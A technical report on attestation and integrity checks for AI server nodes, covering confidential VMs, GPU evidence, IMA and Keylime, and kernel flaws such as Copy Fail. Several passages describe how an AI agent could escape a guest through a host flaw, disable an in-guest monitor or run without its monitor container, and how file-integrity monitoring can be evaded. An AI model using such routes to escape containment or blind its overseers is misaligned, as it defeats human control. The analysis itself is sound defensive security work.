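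Intel and AMD have published advisories, but SC Media reports that neither plans to issue mitigations. Both companies treat this kind of physical attack as outside what their products are designed to stop. An operator therefore cannot fix this with a firmware update, as it could with Fabricked.

The damage depends on which keys the verifier accepts. If it accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor, an attacker can buy one server, extract its key at home and use it to sign false evidence for a machine anywhere. If the verifier accepts only the processors that the operator recorded at installation, the attacker has to extract a key from one of those. WireTap made a similar recommendation to blockchain networks that had let anyone with an SGX machine join, advising them to require further permission before trusting a new node.

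Intel and AMD can also revoke a key if they learn that someone has stolen it. But extraction leaves no trace in the signatures, so a careful thief could use the key for a long time before anyone noticed.

### What an operator can assume and a tenant cannot

An operator checking its own nodes often worries most about remote intruders. It chose the servers, controls the building and can record each TPM's key at installation. When defending against a remote intruder, it can reasonably assume that nobody is tapping the TPM's wiring or fitting an interposer.

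A tenant who distrusts the operator cannot assume any of this, because the operator's staff can open the server, replace its firmware and use the BMC as part of their normal work.

| Assumption | Operator guarding against remote intruders | Tenant guarding against the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tampers with the hardware | Reasonable in a well-guarded building | Unsafe, since the operator has access |
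| The first firmware block is genuine | Reasonable if the operator checks its suppliers | Unsafe, since the operator can replace the board |
| The BMC is under honest control | Only if the operator patches and isolates it | Unsafe, since the operator's staff run it |
| A virtual TPM on the host is sound | Reasonable while the hypervisor is intact | Unsafe, since the operator controls the host |
| The processor maker's keys and firmware are sound | Necessary | Necessary |

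Fabricked requires an attacker who controls the hypervisor and firmware. Confidential VMs exist to protect a tenant from a host with this much control, so the attack defeats the main reason for using them. It adds little against ordinary virtual machines, because such an attacker can already read their memory.

The operator cannot always count on physical security either. A technician may be bribed, or the operator may keep its servers in another company's building. A remote intruder who takes over a BMC can do some of what a person standing at the machine could do, including controlling its power and firmware. An operator worried about these cases should rely less on physical security, even for its own nodes.

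Some tenants fall between the two columns. A lab might trust a large cloud company's guards, cameras and audits to prevent anyone from fitting an interposer, but not trust every administrator with access to the host's software. Fabricked is a serious threat to this lab. TEE.fail is a smaller one, provided that the lab's verifier accepts only processors known to be in that company's buildings. Otherwise, an attacker could use a key taken from a server somewhere else.

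## What a lab can check on rented machines

A lab that rents a server can check much less than the server's owner can. The owner can open the machine, rewrite its firmware and compare its TPM with a record made at installation. The lab gets only the evidence that the rental exposes, which often doesn't cover the kernel or hypervisor that separates its jobs from other customers'.

### Four views of one machine

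The draft MITRE framework by Spina and colleagues divides the users of attestation evidence into four groups: the cloud provider, the tenant who rents a confidential VM, the operator of the application inside it, and the end user who sends data to that application. The table shows the main evidence available to each group.

| Evidence | Provider | VM tenant | Application operator | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
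| Processor's attestation report | Full | Full | Full | Through the connection |
| Firmware version | Full | Full | Full | Summary |
| GPU's attestation report | None | None | Full | Through the connection, if combined with the processor's |
| Hash of the VM image | None | Full | Full | None |
| Container image digests | None | None | Full | None |
| Files the guest loaded at boot | None | Partial | Full | None |
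| Checks on the running guest kernel | None | None | Full | None |

A lab that rents a confidential VM and runs its own containers there is both tenant and application operator, so it can see everything in the table's fourth column. However, the table covers only the hardware and the guest, not the host's kernel or hypervisor. The provider checks its hosts' TPM evidence and secure boot status, but in the framework these results go only to the provider's internal systems, so a lab that wants them has to negotiate for them.

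The lab also has to decide who checks the report. It can verify the processor's certificate chain itself, back to Intel's or AMD's root certificate. Or it can accept a signed token from a service that has already checked the report. The cloud provider or the chipmaker may run that service. Spina and colleagues consider no option best in every case. But a lab that wants protection from its provider gains little from a token the provider issued, since a dishonest provider could issue one for any machine.

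### Bare metal, ordinary VMs and confidential VMs

What the lab can verify depends on the kind of machine it rents:

| | Bare metal | Ordinary VM | Confidential VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel in the lab's evidence | The lab's own, directly on the hardware | The lab's guest kernel | The lab's guest kernel |
| Signer | The server's TPM | Usually a virtual TPM that the provider runs | The processor, with a key that Intel or AMD certifies |
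| What the lab takes on the provider's word | Which TPM is in the server, the state of the BMC and DPUs, physical security | All of that, plus the host kernel, the hypervisor and the virtual TPM | Physical security, and how well the host contains other guests |

With *bare-metal* rental, the lab gets a whole server and installs its own operating system. Its evidence therefore covers the kernel that isolates its jobs from each other. The lab can build a kernel image, calculate the expected PCR 11 value and compare it with the reported value after each boot. For this evidence, the lab depends on the provider mainly to confirm which server a TPM belongs to. It also has to trust that the provider removed anything the last tenant left in the BMC or the network cards.

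With an ordinary VM, the lab can measure its guest kernel, but the result is only as reliable as the host that runs the virtual TPM.

With a confidential VM, the lab doesn't have to trust most of the host's software with its secrets, but it also doesn't get a measurement of that software. The design treats the host as hostile, so the guest's report doesn't need to include the host's kernel.

If the lab rents a managed service, the provider may choose the guest kernel as well. The lab then needs reference values from the provider, or a published image it can inspect.

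### From launch to the release of a key

Suppose the example node has GPU confidential computing and TDX, Intel's counterpart to SEV-SNP, turned on, and the lab wants to load encrypted weights. The process is:

1. The hypervisor asks the TDX module, Intel's software in a protected mode of the processor, to create the VM. The module hashes the VM's initial firmware into a register that stays fixed for the VM's lifetime.
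2. The firmware starts the lab's kernel. As it boots, the guest extends four more registers, which work like PCRs.
3. The verifier sends a random number. An agent in the guest requests a report and can add 64 bytes of its own data, such as a hash of the random number and the public key for its connection.
4. The TDX module produces a report with this data and the register values. Another protected program on the server checks the report and signs it, which turns it into a quote.
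5. The agent gets a report from each GPU. The GPU signs it with a key that NVIDIA fused into the chip during manufacture. The report includes the firmware version and whether confidential mode is on.
6. The verifier checks this evidence much as it would a TPM quote. If everything matches, a key service sends the decryption key into the VM.

On AMD servers, the PSP measures the VM's initial memory at launch. SEV-SNP has no registers that the guest can extend later, so the lab has to make sure this measurement covers its kernel, for instance by including the kernel's hash in the initial memory. The lab can also use a virtual TPM that runs inside the confidential VM.

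The GPU must send its own report because the processor's report cannot show whether GPU memory is protected. Spina and colleagues require the random numbers in both reports to come from the same inputs, so that an attacker cannot combine a new processor report with an old GPU report. The shared inputs don't prove that the GPU is in the same server as the processor, so the lab relies on the measured guest software to contact the attached GPU and not pass the request to another one.

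The example node needs eight GPU reports, and the verifier should reject the whole node if any of them fails. If the verifier checked only one GPU, the lab could send part of its model to an unprotected GPU.

NVIDIA runs a service that checks the combined evidence against its list of accepted measurements. A lab that uses it has to trust NVIDIA as a service operator as well as a chipmaker. The lab can instead check the GPU's certificates and measurements itself, though it still needs NVIDIA's reference values.

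NVIDIA states that attestation is "typically a one-time startup event" and adds no delay to individual requests. Encryption, however, reduces performance while the model runs. In NVIDIA's own tests of one large model on newer B300 GPUs, confidential computing reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%.

A single check at startup works well for releasing a key, because the lab needs the result before it sends the key. It works less well for containing an agent, because the agent may run for days after the check and a later quote would only repeat the boot measurements.

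### Protecting a guest and containing it

A confidential VM protects the guest from the host. To contain a workload, an operator has to protect the host and its other guests from the workload. Evidence for one of these properties may not be evidence for the other, though people often treat them as the same because both involve "isolation".

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that confidential computing does not defend against a malicious guest image from the model's provider or against vulnerable inference code inside the VM. An image can contain an attack on the host and still match its reference value. The attestation report would then correctly show that this image had booted in a protected VM, without revealing the attack.

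Suppose a lab runs a coding agent in a confidential VM on the example node. The guest's report is clean, but the host's kernel has the October 2026 network flaw described in the first section. The agent uses the flaw to gain some control over the host. A new guest report would still be clean, because the flaw and any damage are outside the guest.

Memory encryption also makes the agent harder to watch. The host can observe network traffic and turn off the VM, but it cannot read the VM's memory. The lab can run a monitor inside the guest, but an agent that takes over the guest's kernel could disable the monitor.

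Whether a clean guest report helps with containment depends on which boundary the workload would have to cross:

| Boundary | Does the report help? |
|---|---|
| From one container to another in the same guest | Yes. The guest's kernel enforces this boundary, and the report covers it |
| From a container to the rest of the guest | Yes, for the same reason |
| From the guest to the host | No. The report doesn't cover the host's kernel or hypervisor |
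| From the guest, through the host, to an ordinary VM | No |
| From the guest, through the host, to another confidential VM | No, but that VM's own protection may keep its memory private |

The report is most useful when the lab runs many jobs as containers in one confidential VM. The guest kernel then isolates the jobs from each other, and the report can support premises 1 to 3 for that kernel. It doesn't establish premises 4 and 5, so the kernel may have a flaw, or an attacker may have changed it since the guest booted.

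If every tenant uses a confidential VM, an agent that breaks into the host should still be unable to read other tenants' memory, though it could shut down their VMs or attack their network connections. If it also gained control of the main firmware, it might defeat the hardware's protection with an attack such as Fabricked.

A lab that relies on the host to contain a workload needs evidence about the host. It can rent bare metal and measure the host's kernel itself, or ask the provider for signed host measurements. Apple's arrangement with Google, described in the section on reference values, is unusual because its promise also covers the host.

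### Data that leaves through permitted channels

An agent in a confidential VM can leak weights or data through the VM's ordinary network connection, without breaking out of the VM. The VM also shares some memory with the host for network and disk traffic, and any program that can write to that memory may be able to send secrets out.

*Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) argues that confidential VMs therefore force a tenant to trust all the code that can reach these channels. The tenant can review a fixed program beforehand, but an agent may write and run new code after attestation.

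The MICA system lets tenants set rules for which VMs may share memory with each other or with the host. The firmware enforces these rules and includes them in the attestation evidence. For example, a lab could allow an agent's VM to communicate only with another VM that runs a network filter. The agent could then run any code, but its traffic would have to go through the filter. An outside party could verify this arrangement before sending any secrets.

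Setting the rules took about 1.5 seconds. Attesting a group of two VMs took 246 milliseconds, and a group of three took 598. MICA comes closer to containment than an ordinary guest report does, because it restricts what the guest can send. But the prototype runs only on Arm's confidential computing design, so a lab could not use it on the example node's Intel processors. It also doesn't stop leaks through timing or rule out errors in what the filter lets through.

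### Which containers are running in the guest

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that puts each Kubernetes pod in its own confidential VM. Yang, Wang and colleagues found that it attests the guest's operating system but does not measure the container images that run there (*Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, 2026). A verifier can therefore confirm that the VM is running a trusted kernel, but not that it is running the lab's inference server.

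This correctly describes what the system measures, but the project can also control images another way. Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* describes a policy that the lab attaches to the pod. The policy can block commands from the host and list the exact digests of the images the guest may start. With TDX or SEV-SNP, the system puts a hash of the settings file containing this policy into the signed report. The guest refuses to start if the file doesn't match the hash, and the verifier can reject any hash the lab didn't approve.

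The lab doesn't need to measure each image as long as it trusts the measured guest to enforce the policy's list of allowed images. But if the policy allows any image, the report can show no problem even when the guest runs the wrong one, so the verifier has to check the policy's hash as well as the kernel's.

Slides from a talk at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, explain why the developers chose a policy over a log of everything the guest starts. Some processors lack registers to record events while a VM is running. Some settings also vary between clusters, which makes the resulting measurements hard to predict.

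Policies also have gaps, and Edgeless Systems lists several in Contrast, its product for confidential containers. The host can start a pod's containers in any order or leave some out. If a pod has an AI agent in one container and its monitor in another, the policy would not prevent the host from starting the agent without the monitor. Contrast also doesn't check the integrity of any volume except the container's root volume.

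### Attesting individual pods

Yang and colleagues propose dstack-capsule, which runs many pods in one confidential VM and gives each pod its own evidence. It works as follows:

1. The VM boots, and its registers record the operating system and an attestation agent.
2. The cluster installs system pods that need special privileges. It then triggers a *privilege fuse*, a one-way switch after which the VM rejects new pods that ask for such privileges.
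3. When a pod requests evidence, the agent uses the guest's kernel to identify which pod is asking.
4. The agent hashes the pod's identity together with a hash of its full description, and the processor includes the result in the signed quote.
5. The verifier calculates the expected hash from the description it approved and compares the two.

The description includes the pod's images, commands and environment variables. The lab should still name each image by digest rather than by tag, because someone could move a tag to another image without changing the description's hash.

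The developers didn't add each pod to a measurement register because pods start and stop, and a verifier would have needed the full history of pods on the VM to interpret the register's value. In their test, starting 20 pods after the switch left the register unchanged. They also tried to make one pod impersonate another, but the agent ignored the false identity and reported the real one.

The guest's kernel matters more in dstack-capsule, where pods share one, than in Confidential Containers, where each pod has its own. A pod that exploits the shared kernel could reach the other pods and possibly make the agent request quotes in their names, and the registers would still hold their clean values.

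Sharing a kernel saves a lot of memory when pods are small. Yang and colleagues measured about 2,075 MB of overhead per pod in Confidential Containers, which limits a 64 GB machine to about 30 pods. Their system used 793 MB for the shared software and about 2 MB for each extra pod. They ran 86 idle pods in 1.1 GB and reached Kubernetes' pod limit before running out of memory.

These figures come from tests with idle programs, and several of the developers work for Phala, the company behind dstack. The memory saving would also matter less on a GPU node. If the example node ran eight jobs with one GPU each, separate VMs would add about 8 × 2,075 MB, or 16.6 GB. That is less than 1% of the node's 2 TB of main memory, a small overhead for giving each job its own kernel. A service that runs hundreds of small agent sandboxes would have a stronger reason to share a kernel between them.

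### What AI companies say they do

Google has published the most detailed account of attestation in use on its own machines. In the system it described in May 2024, each machine needs a credential to communicate with the rest of the fleet, and its Titan chip decrypts that credential only if the machine has booted the intended firmware and kernel. A machine that boots anything else cannot receive jobs until Google repairs it. After fixing a kernel flaw, Google issues credentials that a machine can decrypt only after booting the new kernel, and revokes the old credentials.

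Google receives this evidence as the owner of the machines. Customers do not receive each host's measurements, so they have to rely on Google's account of the system. Google does give customers evidence about their own workloads through Confidential Space, which runs containers in confidential VMs. Google's *Attestation assertions* shows that its tokens can include the signatures on a container image, so a key service can check who approved the container as well as which system booted.

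Cohere, which develops language models, offers an inference service called Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the service runs inference in confidential VMs and uses Intel's attestation service to verify them. This protects prompts and weights from the cloud operator, but the guest VM's attestation report would not show that the host could contain a malicious model.

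Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), which describes plans and early research, proposes a small program, the *loader*, that decrypts data and weights and passes them to the AI chips. The loader runs in its own VM, and a key server releases keys only after checking TPM evidence of what that VM booted. The larger, frequently changing part of the inference software never has access to the decrypted data.

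Anthropic planned to rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the building, because the technology for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips was not yet well established. A provider that controlled the hypervisor could therefore have undermined the design's protection. Anthropic presented the design as a sketch and said it was too early to predict which features would follow.

In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for platform security and the physical security of data centres to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, with a target date of July 2027. It said these areas matter more as it builds its own data centres and uses more bare-metal machines. Bare-metal machines would let it measure the host's kernel directly instead of relying on a provider's hypervisor.

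The roadmap also reports a working prototype that checks whether production outputs came from a particular set of model weights. This check does not attest the host, because an altered kernel could copy the weights while the server still used them to produce the right outputs. Anthropic has redacted parts of the roadmap to avoid helping attackers, so it may already use undisclosed host checks.

OpenAI's main public statement on this subject is a proposal, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), which called for six security measures. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*, one was to make GPUs cryptographically verifiable and keep weights encrypted until they are loaded. A 2026 OpenAI job advertisement mentions "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements" for hardware, which suggests the work is continuing. Neither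 the proposal nor the advertisement shows that OpenAI attests the machines it owns or rents.

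## Integrity after boot: modules, files and containers

The example node's boot record usually leaves out the GPU driver, the container runtime and the Kubernetes agent, because they load after the kernel has started. Linux can check this software too. Some checks block software that fails, while others only record a hash for a verifier to examine.

| Check | When it happens | What it covers | Effect |
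|---|---|---|---|
| Module signature | When a module loads | Code that joins the kernel, such as the GPU driver | Blocks, if the operator requires signatures |
| Lockdown | When a program tries to use a restricted feature | Known ways for root to change the running kernel | Blocks |
| dm-verity | When the kernel reads a block from disk | Every file on a read-only disk image | Blocks |
| IMA measurement | Before a program opens or runs a file, usually once until the file changes | Files that a policy selects | Records |
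| IMA appraisal | As above | Files that a policy selects | Blocks, in enforcing mode |

### Signed modules and lockdown

A malicious kernel module can disable every other protection on the node. To prevent this, the kernel's publisher signs each module when building it and puts the matching public key inside the kernel. The kernel checks a module's signature before loading it. If the operator requires signatures, the kernel refuses any module without an accepted one. If the operator doesn't, the kernel still loads such a module but sets a warning flag.

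The kernel makes this check only once, so it won't detect a later change to the module's code in memory. It also accepts old modules with known flaws if their signatures are valid.

Root has other ways to alter a running kernel. For example, Linux has traditionally let root write directly to physical memory or jump from the running kernel into another one without resetting the machine. *Lockdown* turns off features like these. Its integrity mode blocks features that let root change the kernel, and its confidentiality mode also blocks those that let root read the kernel's secrets. Many distributions turn on integrity mode when secure boot is on. An operator can also request it on the kernel's command line, which PCR 11 covers in a unified kernel image. Nobody can relax the mode through normal means until the next restart.

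With both protections on, a workload that escapes its container and becomes root can't load a malicious module without exploiting a flaw in the kernel or in a signed module. Lockdown doesn't protect against such flaws, because it restricts only features that work as intended.

### Signing a GPU driver

A distribution's key doesn't cover GPU drivers from other sources. A driver module also has to match the kernel that loads it, so an operator may have to rebuild the driver after a kernel update. The rebuilt module has no signature that the kernel accepts.

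An operator could let each node sign its own driver after every update. But the node would then need the private key, and an intruder with root access could use that key to sign a malicious module. It is safer to sign the driver on another machine. Strzelczyk and Eidelman describe how to do this for virtual machines on Google's Compute Engine:

1. The operator generates a signing key and a certificate.
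2. The operator creates a fresh VM with secure boot off. It doesn't need a GPU.
3. The operator installs the GPU driver on this VM and signs it.
4. The operator makes a disk image from the VM and adds the certificate to the image's list of trusted certificates.
5. New GPU machines start from this image with secure boot on.

Google provides a script that carries out all five steps in up to 30 minutes. The operator should keep the private key off the VM's disk, because the disk becomes the image and every machine started from it would have a copy of the key. The VM must also be uncompromised, since an intruder could alter the driver before the operator signs it.

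The operator of a physical server needs to add the certificate to a list in the firmware or bootloader, which can change the boot measurements. For some kernels, Ubuntu also distributes prebuilt NVIDIA modules that it has signed. Using them would save the example node's operator this step.

### Read-only images with dm-verity

Module signatures don't cover the container runtime or the Kubernetes agent, which are ordinary programs. An operator can put both on a read-only disk image and have the kernel check the image with *dm-verity*.

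The operator's build system divides the image into blocks of 4 KB and hashes each one. A 4 KB block has room for 128 SHA-256 hashes. The build system packs the hashes into new blocks, hashes those, and repeats this until only one block remains. The hash of that block is the *root hash*. For a 4 GB image, the numbers of blocks are:

`1,048,576 data blocks → 8,192 hash blocks → 64 → 1`

When the kernel reads a data block from the disk, it hashes the block and checks the result against the hashes above it, up to the root. It therefore never has to scan all 4 GB. If a hash doesn't match, the read fails.

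An attacker who could replace the root hash could replace the whole image, so the operator has to protect that hash. If the hash is on the command line of a unified kernel image, PCR 11 covers it. A verifier that accepts one value of PCR 11 then also accepts one exact version of every file on the disk image, including the runtime and the agent. This covers much of what measured boot alone does not.

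The node still needs writable storage for logs, container images and job data, and dm-verity doesn't protect any of it. Root can also mount another file system over a directory, so that the usual path to a program leads to a different file. The node would then run the wrong program even though all the protected blocks were still correct.

### Hashing files as programs use them

Linux's *Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA)*, proposed in 2004, continues the record of hashes after boot. It works with writable disks as well as read-only ones. *Privacy-Preserving Container Attestation* (Ferro, Bravi and colleagues, 2026) describes how IMA records files. Before a program reads or runs a file that the operator's policy selects, IMA hashes the file and adds an entry with the file's hash and path to a list in memory. IMA then hashes the entry and extends a PCR, usually PCR 10, with the result.

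The sample IMA list in Ferro and colleagues' article starts with a summary of the boot measurements, followed by the first program to run and the libraries it loaded, including `liblzma.so.5.2.4` from the xz project. If a node had loaded the backdoored version 5.6.0, its list would have contained that file's hash. An operator can use a bill of materials to find which images include a library, and IMA lists to find which nodes have loaded it.

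A verifier replays this list just as it replays the boot event log. It then compares every entry with a list of accepted files, called an *allowlist*. It can't compare the final value of PCR 10 with a fixed reference value, because programs start in a slightly different order each time.

IMA measurement doesn't stop anything from running, but *appraisal*, another IMA function, compares a file with a stored hash or signature and can refuse access if they differ. *IMA and EVM Concepts*, in the IMA documentation, compares appraisal to secure boot and notes that it needs neither a TPM nor a remote verifier. Appraisal itself therefore gives a remote party no evidence, so that party has to confirm from the node's measured settings that appraisal was on. IMA can also add file hashes to the system's audit log, which helps with investigations.

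IMA covers the contents of files, while a companion called EVM covers their metadata, such as the owner and permissions. An attacker may be able to give an unchanged program more power by changing its permissions. According to openSUSE's *SDB:Ima evm*, EVM can protect the metadata with a secret key from the TPM. The running kernel can use this key to update the protection when a file legitimately changes, but someone who edits the disk while the machine is off doesn't have the key.

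### Continuous attestation with Keylime

Keylime is an open-source system that collects IMA lists and checks them repeatedly. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory originally developed it, according to *Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge* (2024). *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes its four parts. The *agent*, *registrar* and *verifier* do the jobs of the attestation agent, registration service and verifier described in the section on remote attestation. The agent also sends the IMA list, and the verifier sends an alert when a node fails a check. Administrators manage the nodes with a command-line tool called the *tenant*.

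If a node uses a file that the IMA policy selects but the allowlist doesn't contain, Keylime puts the node in a failed state, according to Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring*.

*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) tested this on rented servers. The researchers ran a script that was not on the allowlist, and Keylime detected it in under a second. Keylime could then isolate the server by revoking the keys for its network and disk encryption. As a stress test, the researchers also compiled a Linux kernel while IMA measured every program that ran and every file that root read, and they found no noticeable slowdown. Speed was therefore not the main obstacle, but a test with one planted script is little evidence of how often the system would be wrong in daily use.

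Ruffin, Wang and colleagues examined that question in their 2025 case study, *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice*. Sasaki and colleagues report that the study's experiments showed that unexpected operating system updates cause false alarms. If 500 nodes install a fix for a common library overnight and the new file is not on the allowlist, each node fails attestation as soon as a program loads the file. An intruder's program on one of them is then easy to overlook among the false alarms.

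The study also found five weaknesses that let an attacker evade detection. Sasaki and colleagues say that dynamically generated policies reduce these problems, but that verification still depends on continuous online monitoring. An operator could generate such a policy by adding the new files' hashes to the allowlist before rolling out each update. Keylime's users are still concerned about tools for this. In their conference talk *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge*, Sturmann and Peters (2025) listed easier policy generation and update handling among the needs of practical attestation.

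### Changes that the file list misses

In February 2025, Nicholas Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, reported several problems with Keylime and IMA to the Linux developers who work on file integrity. Two of the problems arise because IMA normally records each file only once between node restarts.

Operators often tell Keylime to ignore certain directories, such as those for temporary files. An intruder can run a malicious program in an ignored directory first. IMA records the program, but Keylime skips the entry. The intruder then moves the program to a directory that Keylime does check, on the same file system, and runs it again. IMA treats it as the same file and adds no entry, so Keylime does not check the program. An operator can prevent this by checking the hash of every entry, wherever the file was, but will get more false alarms from harmless temporary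 files.

Old software causes a similar problem. Suppose a node ran a flawed program last week and the operator has since replaced it with a fixed version. If an intruder runs a remaining copy of the old file, IMA may add no entry because it already recorded that file. The list shows that the old version ran at some point since boot, but not that it ran again after the update.

Scripts are a larger gap on AI nodes, where much of the software is written in Python. IMA measures a script as a program if a user runs it directly, but if the user runs it through Python, as in `python train.py`, IMA may record only the interpreter. The allowlist will contain the interpreter, so the node passes no matter what the script does.

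An operator can have IMA measure every file that programs read, but Wang expected this to be unmanageable and too slow. The 2019 test showed no such slowdown, but it covered only files that root read, during one kind of job. GPU nodes also read very large files. If IMA hashed 2 GB per second, a 400 GB file of model weights would add 200 seconds to a job's start. To avoid this delay, the policy would have to measure scripts but not weights, which isn't easy because the kernel treats both as ordinary files.

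Linux has since added a kernel check that an interpreter can call to determine whether it should run a script, and IMA can measure the script during that check. This works only with interpreters whose developers have added the call. A malicious program could also read instructions from a file without calling the check.

The sample policy in Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* leaves some file systems unmeasured, so their files do not appear in the record. One is the file system Linux uses to present information about running processes. Excluding it is sensible because the kernel generates its files. Policies often also exclude temporary file systems held in memory, which is riskier because users can put programs there.

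### Which container used the file

IMA was designed to keep one measurement list for one system. On the example node, that list mixes entries from the host and every container. If an unknown program appears in the list, the verifier may be unable to determine whether to stop one job or cut off the whole node.

Giving each container its own PCR would solve this, but a TPM has only 24. If containers share a register, its value depends on the order of events. In the toy register from the section on measured boot, suppose container A loads a file with measurement 5 and container B loads one with measurement 9. If A goes first, the register ends at 31 × 5 + 9 = 164. If B goes first, it ends at 31 × 9 + 5 = 284. Both values are legitimate, so the verifier needs the full list of measurements even to check only one container.

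*Privacy-preserving Remote Attestation of pods in Kubernetes* (Caradonna, 2025) reviews several attempts to separate the entries. In 2019, a group at Peking University built Container-IMA, which gives each container a separate list and a simulated PCR in the kernel's memory. The system combines the simulated PCRs into one hash and extends a real PCR with it. It identifies each container by the namespace that gives the container its own view of the file system, so it can't distinguish containers in the same namespace. Caradonna considers this a particular problem for Kubernetes.

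Researchers at the Polytechnic University of Turin instead kept one list and labelled each entry. Linux already puts each container's processes in a control group, and Kubernetes includes the pod's identifier in that group's path. The researchers changed IMA to record the path, so a verifier can sort the entries by pod. If an entry belongs to an unregistered pod, the verifier rejects the whole host. If a registered pod uses a file that isn't on its allowlist, the operator replaces the pod and keeps trusting the host.

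Replacing only the pod is reasonable when the unknown file is a harmless library from the wrong version of an image, but harder to justify if the file could be an attack tool. All pods on a node share its kernel, so the tool may already have altered the host by the time the verifier reads the entry.

A shared list also reveals to each tenant what other tenants are running. Caradonna's design leaves only the PCR number and the entry's hash in other pods' entries. The tenant's verifier can still replay the list, because IMA extends PCR 10 with that hash. However, a tenant could hash the expected entry for a well-known program and look for a match, so Caradonna adds a random number to each entry before hashing it. A number shared by all entries would give little protection if tenants could read it in their own entries.

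Ferro and colleagues use *IMA namespaces*, a recent extension that gives each container its own list. The extension alone doesn't connect these lists to the TPM, so a remote verifier can't rely on them. They added a layer that coordinates the containers' use of the TPM, and extended Keylime to check the result. They tested it on physical machines and reported negligible extra time for attestation.

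Operators can avoid some of this work by restricting what a container may load. *C8s* (2026) describes an architecture for pods in confidential VMs, where the launch measurement can't include the container image because the pod downloads it later. The measured settings can instead include a list of permitted image digests, as in Confidential Containers, or a customer's public key, so that the pod accepts only images the customer has signed. The customer can also encrypt the image and release the key only to a pod that passes attestation. All three methods control which image starts, but they don't record what a program in the container later downloads and runs, as an IMA list might.

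All these versions of IMA run inside the kernel they help to protect. *PDRIMA* (2025) points out that an attacker who takes over the kernel can therefore undermine them. The attacker can't remove earlier measurements from PCR 10, but can stop IMA from adding new ones.

### Copy Fail

When Linux reads a file, it keeps a copy in an area of memory called the *page cache*, so that the next program to use the file doesn't have to wait for the disk. Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), disclosed on 29 April 2026, let ordinary users change the cached copy of any file they could read, and so become root. As with Fragnesia, the file on disk stayed the same. The flaw had been in Linux since 2017. It was in a genuine part of the kernel, so module signing offered no protection, and the attack didn't need any of the features that lockdown blocks.

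Sources disagree on whether integrity checks would detect the change. CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) warns that the change can bypass checksums and file integrity checks. Xint Code's disclosure page, *Copy Fail*, says in one answer that no checksum would mismatch, but in another that file integrity tools would probably detect the change while the altered copy was in memory, and that strict IMA enforcement would catch it before the program ran.

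The result depends on which copy a check reads:

| Check | What it reads | Result while the altered copy is in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the disk, taken with the machine off | The disk | The original hash |
| dm-verity | Blocks as they arrive from the disk | No error, because the block was correct when it arrived |
| An ordinary hashing tool on the running node | The cached copy | A different hash |
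| IMA, if it has not yet hashed the file | The cached copy | A different hash, and appraisal can block the program |
| IMA, if it has already hashed the file | Normally nothing, because it reuses its earlier result | No new entry |

Xint Code is right about ordinary hashing tools, which read files through the page cache just as programs do. But a tool that runs once a night would catch the altered copy only if it ran while that copy was still in the cache. The copy disappears when the node restarts or the kernel needs the memory for something else, and an attacker who has become root can also clear it.

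Whether IMA detects Copy Fail's change to a file depends on when IMA last hashed that file. IMA stores the result for each file and normally reuses it. It discards the result if a program changes the file through an ordinary write, or if the kernel drops its own record of the file to save memory. Copy Fail bypassed the normal route for writing files, and the kernel did not mark the cached copy as changed, so the change did not trigger a new hash.

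Suppose the example node starts at 9:00 and runs a system program at 9:05. IMA records the correct hash. At 14:00, a workload uses Copy Fail to alter the cached copy, and at 14:01 the altered program runs as root. IMA reuses its result from 9:05 and adds no entry, so the altered program doesn't change PCR 10. A Keylime check at 14:10 finds the correct hash in the list and passes the node, unless the attacker has also used a file that is not on the allowlist. If the node had not used the program before 14:00, IMA would have hashed the altered copy at 14:01 and the check would have failed.

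Xint Code's claim about IMA depends on IMA measuring the file on every read, which it doesn't normally do for files on a local disk. CERT's warning therefore better describes how IMA would handle programs that a node has already run since boot.

The page cache is also shared between containers. Xint Code warns that a pod could use the flaw to take over the node and reach other tenants. Labelling IMA entries by container wouldn't necessarily identify the attacker, because the container that used a file may not be the one that changed it.

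The remedy is to install a fixed kernel and confirm that each node has booted it. CERT advises operators to disable the flawed component until then. They can prevent Linux from loading the component if it is a separate module, but if it is built into the kernel, they have to add a command-line option and restart. On a node with a unified kernel image, that option changes PCR 11, so the operator has to approve the new value before restarting.

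MicroVMs limit the damage because each has its own kernel and page cache. CERT notes that an attacker can exploit Copy Fail inside a virtual machine but can't use it directly to escape to the host.

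## Why a clean boot says little about a later compromise

The boot record describes how the example node started. If an attacker changes the kernel in memory three weeks later, the PCRs for the firmware, bootloader and kernel keep their old values, because a PCR changes only when software extends it and the attacker has no reason to do that. The TPM then signs a fresh, genuine quote of those values. Premises 1 to 3 can therefore be true of this node while premise 4, that it is still running what it loaded, is false.

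### How far a clean quote should change an operator's mind

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. For a clean quote, it is

`LR = P(clean quote | sound node) / P(clean quote | compromised node)`

where P(A | B) is the probability of A if B is true. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds that the node is sound:

`odds after the quote = odds before the quote × LR`

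A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were.

Suppose 98% of sound nodes give a clean quote, and the rest fail because of harmless changes such as a moved card. A node that an attacker compromised after boot started in the same way as a sound one, so it also has a 98% chance of passing. A clean quote is therefore equally likely from either node (0.98 / 0.98 = 1). An altered bootloader leaves a different hash in PCR 4. If one in 1,000 nodes with an altered bootloader passes because somebody approved the wrong value, a clean quote is 980 times as likely from a sound node as from one of these (0.98 / 0.001 = 980).

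In a cluster of 10,000 nodes, the numbers might be:

| Condition of the node | Nodes before the check | Nodes with a clean quote |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 9,800 | 9,604 |
| Altered bootloader | 100 | 0.1 on average |
| Kernel altered in memory after boot | 100 | 98 |

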